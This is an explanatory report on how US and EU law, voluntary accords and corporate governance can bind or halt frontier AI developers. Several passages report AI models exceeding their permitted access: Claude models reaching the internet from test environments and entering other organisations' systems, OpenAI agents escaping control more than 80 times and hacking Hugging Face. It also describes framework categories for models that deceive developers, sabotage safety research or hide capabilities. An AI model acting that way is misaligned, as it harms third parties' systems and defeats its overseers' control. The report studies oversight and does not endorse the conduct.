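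OpenAI promised that by late October 2026 it would appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It had not named one by September, and the two directors it added in July joined both boards. Both directors run companies that are OpenAI customers.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the deal was announced, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The two requested delays in Kolter's testimony are some evidence of restraint, which partly addresses Weissman's criticism. Bartlett was more optimistic from the start and expected the committee to have a "pretty active role".

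The best reply to the critics is that the directors no longer answer only to one another. Before the agreements, the board could have dissolved the committee quietly. Now it must give advance notice to an attorney general, who can take the dispute to court, and the directors must disregard investors' interests in safety decisions. These terms make it harder for the company to get rid of the committee. They do much less to stop the committee from agreeing too readily, which the overlap between the boards makes likely.

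### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would gain the power to choose a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees are more independent of the business than OpenAI's committee, but they have less direct control over releases. If they objected to a release, they would generally have to act through the directors they had chosen. The main exception is the trust's vote on decisions based on rivals' risks.

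The public has no right to enforce the trust's terms. According to Anthropic's 2023 account, the company can enforce them, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of its shares for long enough. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had a conversion to review or the chance to demand promises in return. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

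## The White House accord of September 2026

Six AI companies made safety promises to President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026 in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to outside audits and board oversight, but it gives nobody the power to stop a release and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Delaware and California could extract promises from OpenAI because the company needed them not to oppose its restructuring. By contrast, the six companies asked Trump for nothing in return and had no deal that he could hold up.

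### Who signed, and why then

The accord, which Trump posted on Truth Social, has one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that four chief executives signed: Jensen Huang (NVIDIA), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). Elon Musk signed for xAI, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign, and neither did any developer based outside the United States.

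Three of the six companies had recently admitted losing control of models during tests. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

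Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It gives his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The order does not regulate developers' conduct, but the definition could matter if Congress adopts it, because a statute's definitions determine which companies it covers.

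### The four layers

The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Each company pledges to set up "four layers of controls and audits".

The innermost layer consists of internal controls. Companies must monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples, but sets no capability level at which a company must act. The only outcome it requires is that companies ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". On a strict reading, any repeat of the summer's incidents would breach that commitment.

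The accord next provides for an internal team to check whether the controls are working and see that problems are fixed. It doesn't require this team to be separate from the staff who build the models, and it doesn't protect team members who report something unwelcome.

For the external audit, each company must "partner with" an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. If a company designs a filter to block half of all requests for help with a biological weapon, and the filter does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended. Even a strict auditor would often have no performance target to measure against. OpenAI's framework, for instance, set no figure for how well Astra's cyber safeguards had to perform.

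The outermost layer is an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could presumably fill this role. The accord doesn't define independence, though, so a company could count directors as independent even if they run businesses that buy its models. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

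Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, with internal controls, staff who check them, auditors and a board committee. But a bank also has a government supervisor who can read the auditors' reports and order the bank to change its practices, whereas the accord gives nobody those powers.

### Nothing in the text can stop a release

The accord contains no penalty, sets no deadline for putting the four layers in place, and names no body to judge whether a company has kept its promises. Companies should have processes to resolve issues "promptly", but they decide what counts as an issue and what counts as prompt. Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that it names no auditors.

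The 2026 accord asks companies only to fix problems, not to hold back a dangerous model, and a company can work on a fix while customers go on using the model. A board committee might decide that the only adequate fix is to withdraw the model, but any board could already do that. At Seoul in 2024, by contrast, the signatories undertook not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds.

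The accord improves on the Seoul commitments in one respect. Its six signatories have promised to bring in an outside auditor, whereas the Seoul signatories only had to explain how, if at all, outsiders would help check their adherence.

### What "morally binding" means in law

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". The phrase has no settled legal effect, and it suggests that the parties did not mean to create a legal obligation. American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if it was made in exchange for something and both sides showed that they intended to be bound. Here the government gave nothing in return for the companies' promises. A court can sometimes enforce a one-sided promise for someone who reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, but a customer would struggle to show this because the accord specifies so little.

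The President's signature doesn't give the accord the force of law. Congress makes statutes, and agencies can make binding regulations only under powers that a statute gives them. In Basu's account, Trump compared the document to "a constitution", but a constitution binds a government largely because courts will enforce it. He described the accord more accurately when he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

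A promise that nobody can enforce directly may still have legal consequences. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, it could face a claim for deceiving them, based on the false statement rather than the breach of the accord. The Federal Trade Commission already has an inquiry open into two of the signatories.

The government can also put pressure on a company that embarrasses it, because it buys AI services and controls exports. In June, an export-control order led Anthropic to take two models offline. Executives who signed beside the President may take their promises more seriously for that reason. But this pressure depends on whom an administration wants to punish, so it could spare a favoured company that ignored the accord and penalise another that had complied in full.

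### From October to December

Later steps, including the Super Intelligence Force, which has its own charter, filled some of the gaps in the accord. A charter can organise a body's work, but to fine a developer or take a model off the market, the body would also need a statute or a contract that the developers had signed.

An October directive told companies to report incidents and remedy them, which went considerably further than the accord's requirement that they report problems to their own boards. It is uncertain what penalty, if any, a company would face for concealing an incident. The US executive branch cannot create a duty for a private company simply by announcing one. The Supreme Court established this in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from the Constitution or Congress. A court will therefore punish a company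 for disobeying an order to report incidents only if the order is based on a statute. The June order against Anthropic was based on export-control law. The government could also make reporting a condition of its own contracts, but a company that didn't comply would normally risk losing only that business.

Companies have a reason not to report incidents, since anyone who sues them could use the reports as evidence. Advice in November proposed to address this by limiting liability for companies that report, but advice doesn't change the law. Most claims for injury or damage arise under state law, so to limit liability, Congress would have to override the states, or each state would have to change its own rules.

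The effect of such a limit would depend on what it covered. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's computers and its developer reports the incident. One kind of protection would stop the hospital from using the report in court but let it sue on the strength of its own records, which would encourage reporting with little harm to the victim. Another would cap what the developer had to pay, however careless it had been. That would weaken one of the few financial penalties that developers face now, and a company might come to treat a prompt report as a way to pay less for a foreseeable accident.

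Agreed deadlines followed on 3 December, including one for hiring external auditors. They make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can ask a company on a given date whether it has hired an auditor and whom. Like the accord itself, the deadlines are voluntary, so missing one is not in itself unlawful. A company could also meet the hiring deadline with a contract that lets the auditor examine very little.

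### What an auditor can do with a bad result

Avani Desai, who runs the assurance firm Schellman, regards the lack of standards for auditors as the accord's main gap. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her examples are hard to dismiss. Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't say who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. It could also agree to leave the largest risks out of its review, and customers might read its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

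Desai also considers an evaluator who finds a serious cybersecurity vulnerability in a frontier model, and a developer who disputes the finding or presses for a narrower scope. She argues that the evaluator should stand by the evidence, but the developer then decides whether the finding calls for more testing, a correction or limits on release. She presents this as a normal part of an assessment rather than a flaw. It is the central weakness of relying on audits to bring about suspensions, because the company that wants to release the model still makes the decision.

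The auditor can take the finding to the board committee, which must receive such reports under the accord. If the committee does nothing, the auditor can refuse to give a favourable opinion, or resign. It could warn the public or the government only if its contract allowed that, and companies usually insist on confidentiality. The accord does not require publication, and it does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

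Financial auditors have more leverage. Under the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor of a listed US company who finds a serious illegal act that management won't correct must report it to the board. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so within another business day, even if the auditor resigns. The auditor cannot stop the company from trading, but the finding reaches a regulator that can act. A similar rule for AI would need both a standard that a model had to meet and a regulator with the power to restrict the model.

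Desai mentions as a sign of progress that the accountants' body AICPA and a company called AIUC have combined a standard examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Regular retesting suits models that change between audits. A board would learn sooner that a safeguard had failed, though it could still ignore the result.

### Whether the accord makes a binding rule more likely

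The accord's clearest advantage is speed. The companies signed less than three weeks after the press reported another of Anthropic's incidents, and Congress rarely passes a law that fast. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards as models improve, which would let them change the rules more easily than a legislature could.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt because it feared stopping while careless rivals carried on, and cooperation might help with that problem. Its remaining promises to delay depend on evidence about rivals. Rigorous audits could supply some of that evidence, but only if their results are published. The accord also does nothing about competitors that didn't sign.

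The signatories left open the possibility of legislation. "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," they wrote, in the version printed by Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). They called the controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", whether or not the law requires them. Companies that have said this publicly will find it awkward to oppose a bill that requires the same audits. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

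Others in Washington were more satisfied with the accord. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Opponents in the Senate blocked an AI bill the same day, though the timing doesn't show that the accord caused the defeat. Opponents of the next bill can cite the accord to argue that the industry is already dealing with the problem.

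The companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, which is a reason to doubt that argument, and outsiders can't easily see whether a company's internal controls work. The accord is therefore most likely to contribute to a suspension indirectly, by producing audit reports and board records that a court or regulator could later demand. How useful those records are will depend on how much the companies let their auditors examine.

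## US laws that punish a broken safety promise

Before the six companies signed the White House accord, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it or face a fine. Only California's law is in force so far. None of the three laws lets an official suspend a model. A court can order a company to stop under older laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI under those laws in November 2026.

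### How California made frameworks binding

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires each company to follow the safety standard it has written for itself, rather than one written by the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text.

The act requires "large frontier developers" to have a framework. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, protections, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The company decides what to say about each. The act sets no capability threshold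 and does not require a promise to halt, so a framework with no stopping rule could comply.

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to give outside testers four weeks with every new model before release, then cuts that to four days after a rival launches early. In 2024 this would have been an embarrassment, but it now violates California law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The attorney general can act before anyone is hurt and doesn't need to prove that the model is dangerous.

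SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks or its own compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The act has no such exception for breaking the framework itself, so a developer that honestly misread its own rule could still owe a penalty. The penalty would probably be smaller, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

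The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The maximum is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that the framework duty covers, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, or $1 million every 40 minutes. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the attorney general could try to count each missing safeguard or each day separately. But a hundred maximum fines would have cost OpenAI less than 1 percent of that year's revenue.

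SB 53 mentions injunctions only in its whistleblower protections, which let a court quickly block retaliation against an employee. It does not provide for an injunction against a company that breaks its framework. There may be an indirect route, because the act preserves remedies under existing law. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court forbid any "unlawful" business practice. The attorney general could argue that releasing a model in breach of a framework is such a practice, and ask a judge to halt the release. This is a plausible reading of the two statutes, but it seems that no court has yet ruled on it.

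### What SB 53 leaves out

A framework under SB 53 is a set of protocols for managing "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. The risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

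If a person used a model to plan and direct a $2 billion cyberattack, the attack would probably fall outside this definition because a human was in charge. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers that kind of misuse, but a company could argue that promises about such misuse are not part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

The attorney general must also find out about a breach. Developers publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, but they write both themselves, and no outside auditor checks them. They may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Employees are probably the most promising source, since the act protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general.

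Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not trigger this duty. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed several categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

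In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that the company wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The change would close a gap, but a duty to monitor would not let the state stop the training run in which the conduct occurred.

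### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill than California's in June 2025. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The final text, which she signed in March 2026, follows California's approach and drops the ban on unreasonably risky models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million and that developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model.

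The final act still requires large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services with broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office could use those rules to require more precise frameworks. It would have a weaker legal basis for using them to claim a power to suspend models, because the legislature considered a limit on deployment and removed it.

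Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law resembles the other two, except that developers must hire an independent auditor every year. New York had passed a similar requirement but removed it during negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own standards. This should make breaches easier to find, but a company with lax standards will pass more easily.

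| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a framework begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |

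Most of the Illinois act takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the framework and audit provisions take effect later, and Latham & Watkins gives the date as January 2028. Until then, a developer that breaks its framework does not violate the act.

The federal government has tried to discourage such laws but has not so far displaced these three. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the government would have to persuade a court that the statute is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law, or Congress would have to override it. Neither appears to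 have happened by early December 2026. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the three acts together as essentially a national framework.

California's act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a federal contract could weaken it without any new law. For example, if the Pentagon contracted for a model without a safeguard that the developer's framework required, the developer could argue that California could not punish the omission.

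### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation that a developer had broken SB 53. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

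OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had tested GPT-5.3-Codex and concluded that the model lacked this autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group confirmed this. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

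The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not be sure about the model's autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the framework was ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that a company should clarify an unclear rule before the release that depends on it.

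That last argument is persuasive as a matter of good practice, but a court might not treat it as law. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project. They also tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, which would favour OpenAI. SB 53 lets a company change its framework and gives it 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. If the safety report amounted to an amendment, OpenAI could argue that it had published the change in time. A court would then have to decide whether a company can amend its framework to remove a safeguard in the same document that announces the release.

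The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026. By then OpenAI had released several more capable models, so even a complete victory for the state would come too late to keep GPT-5.3-Codex off the market.

Critics made a similar allegation after the Hugging Face attack. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model responsible seemed to have reached the framework's Critical threshold, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed. If they were right, OpenAI may have broken its promise to halt. Breaking that promise would be a finable violation under SB 53 to the extent that it was part of OpenAI's separate California framework. OpenAI would dispute both points.

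### False promises under federal law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on a false safety promise without an AI statute, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and it generally presumes that explicit product claims matter to buyers.

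The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and a safety framework is a similar document. If a developer tells customers that it never sells a High model without a certain safeguard, then sells one without it, the customers relied on a false statement. The case is harder if the promise concerns an unusual danger that most buyers never consider. A hospital choosing a coding agent may care whether the agent could sabotage its systems, but the developer's threshold for biological weapons probably doesn't affect its choice, and the people most at risk from such a weapon may never have been customers.

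Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An unfairness case does not require a false statement, so a developer could face one without having promised anything.

The FTC's powers are almost the reverse of those in SB 53. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can obtain an order to stop. Most cases end in a settlement in which the company accepts an order, often for 20 years, without admitting fault. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation and count each day or each affected person separately. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated an earlier FTC privacy order. A developer under an FTC order therefore risks much larger penalties than under any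 of the three state laws.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models. A subpoena only compels a company to hand over information. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, and may never do so.

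### What the Rite Aid order stopped

An FTC settlement can keep a company from using a technology. From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers who had done nothing wrong. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. In December 2023 the company agreed to an order that barred it for five years from using facial recognition for security or surveillance. The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

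The order also requires Rite Aid to test and monitor any similar systems it uses later, and to stop using one if it cannot control the risks to consumers. Developers make the same kind of conditional promise in their safety frameworks, but Rite Aid faces penalties if it violates the order. An FTC order could bind an AI developer to its own framework in the same way, and would remain in force even if the developer later rewrote the framework.

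The Rite Aid case is less encouraging as a guide to emergencies. The company had stopped using the system about three years before the order, so the ban only prevented a restart. The facial recognition claim rested on unfairness rather than a false promise. Rite Aid was also in bankruptcy and had little reason to fight over a technology it had given up. A developer whose main product was at stake would resist much harder. The FTC could ask a federal judge for a temporary injunction while its case continued, but it would have to show that it was likely to win and that an injunction served the public interest.

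Whether the FTC will seek such an order also depends on the administration. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the White House told the agency to review orders that might burden AI innovation. A developer that settles with the FTC might later persuade new commissioners to lift the order.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office had negotiated safety terms in OpenAI's restructuring, sued the company on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments under constant monitoring. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. According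 to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, not SB 53. This makes sense if the state mainly wants to change what OpenAI does. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct.

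If the state wins, a judge could forbid OpenAI from running dangerous tests until it had adequate containment. That would be a binding suspension of work inside the company, where the attack began and where SB 53 is weakest. The order would not necessarily affect the models that customers use, because the state accepts in its complaint that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models and objects to their removal during experiments.

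OpenAI said that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the attorney general's office. Bonta disputes that it cooperated. His office subpoenaed the company in September and, according to the complaint, received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A lawsuit gives the state stronger means of getting documents, since a judge can penalise a party that withholds them. Those documents could be valuable even if the state loses, because so little is known about how developers decide to continue risky work.

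Other states have sued over harm to ordinary users. Florida's attorney general alleged in June that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings and concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT, as Fortune (2026) reported. At least eight states were pursuing similar suits by November, according to Boone. These cases concern children's safety, bad medical advice and encouragement of violence or suicide, so court orders would more likely require changes to ChatGPT than stop the release of a frontier model.

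### Can users or investors get an injunction?

Private plaintiffs can ask for an injunction. On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks no damages. The groups quote the companies' warnings about catastrophe and argue that there is no reliable way to control the models.

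Their first obstacle is standing, the right to bring the case. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. The groups have a reasonable argument that they qualify, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a threat to its mission. They would then have to persuade a judge to halt the work of five of the world's largest AI developers, a far broader order than one requiring a single company to keep a specific promise. A customer who had paid for a model because of a false safety claim would have a narrower case and a better chance, but a judge could let the company keep selling the model and order it only to correct the claim.

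Investors have less to gain from an injunction because a suspended model earns nothing, so they would usually prefer compensation. Someone who bought shares relying on a false safety statement can sue for the fall in their value, and the risk of such claims may make companies more careful about what they publish. SB 53 does not help investors, because a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage under the act.

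### The incentive to promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Johnston described SB 53's requirements to Nolan as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", provided the company is honest about the plan and follows it. For example, one developer might promise not to release a model until its safeguards stop 99 percent of attacks, while another with an equally risky model promises only to wait until its safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk. If both release with safeguards that stop 95 percent, the first has plainly broken its framework, but the second can probably defend its decision.

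In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was treating it as High anyway. That precaution exposed OpenAI to the Midas Project's complaint, which alleged that it had left out safeguards for High models. The complaint would have been weaker if OpenAI had waited for definitive evidence, so a developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that classifying a model late is legally safer.

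It is hard to tell whether companies have responded in this way. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened its pledge to halt, but it attributed the change to competition. The better evidence is that Anthropic and OpenAI keep their compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. This separation lets them write the voluntary policies with less legal caution, but it may also leave the most important promises voluntary.

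SB 53's low fines probably give companies little incentive to make their safety promises vaguer. A company has little reason to rewrite its framework to avoid a $1 million penalty if customers and staff would object. Raising the maximum to $1 billion would make companies take their existing promises more seriously but would also give them a much stronger reason to make vague ones, unless the law also set a minimum for what a framework must contain.

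Deception law has the same weakness, since a company that claims less has fewer claims that could prove false. Unfairness and public nuisance law avoid this problem because they concern what a company did and the harm or danger that resulted. A developer that had never published a framework could still face an order under either, but a judge would then have to decide how much risk is too much without a published threshold to apply.

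## European powers to restrict or recall a model

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a power that the American states left out of their laws. It can also fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and by early December the Commission had not used them to take any model off the market. In 2023, an Italian regulator used data protection law to force ChatGPT offline in Italy for four weeks.

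### Duties for the most capable models

The EU's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with equivalent impact. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate models below that figure as posing systemic risk.

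Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. These duties apply to any company that supplies such a model to the EU market, wherever the company is based. They also apply whatever the company has promised, so a developer can't escape them by writing a vague safety framework. But the act doesn't specify how far a developer must reduce a risk.

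Independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice in 2025 that fills in some of the detail. Its safety chapter requires each signatory to write a framework, define the level of risk it will accept and send the document to the AI Office. If a model's risks are unacceptable, the signatory undertakes to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall it, as necessary. This goes further than OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies, which have no specific rule for withdrawal, but each signatory still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

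The European Commission's list of signatories to the code includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation, and said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Meta has the same duties under the act as the companies that signed the code. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, but a company that declines to sign lacks that legal certainty, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explained. It has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. A signatory that breaks the code does not automatically break the law, because the Commission would still have to show a breach of the act. However, the signatory would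 have the awkward task of explaining why a standard it had publicly accepted was not the right one.

### Requests for information and evaluations

Many of the sanctions in earlier sections depend on evidence that the developer controls. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents a developer must keep about its model, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined even if its model is safe.

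If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing and may require access to the model, including its source code.

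The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows this access to cover the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. This stops the company from tuning its safeguards to the test, and goes well beyond the audits in the White House accord.

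The AI Office may lack the staff to make full use of this access. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to an Agence Europe report by Pisonero Hernández. OpenAI and Anthropic each have far more people who know their models. Outside experts can help, but they must be independent of the developer, which rules out some of the best-qualified candidates.

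### The power to restrict, withdraw or recall

Article 93 allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU;
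- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties, so the Commission would normally need an evaluation before it could make a developer strengthen its safeguards. The text attaches no such condition to a withdrawal. A developer could argue that the same condition must apply to both, because it would make no sense to require more evidence for a new filter than for a recall. It could also rely on the EU principle of proportionality, which requires the Commission to choose the least restrictive measure that would work. A withdrawal is therefore most likely to survive a challenge if the Commission has evaluated the model and can explain why better safeguards would not be enough.

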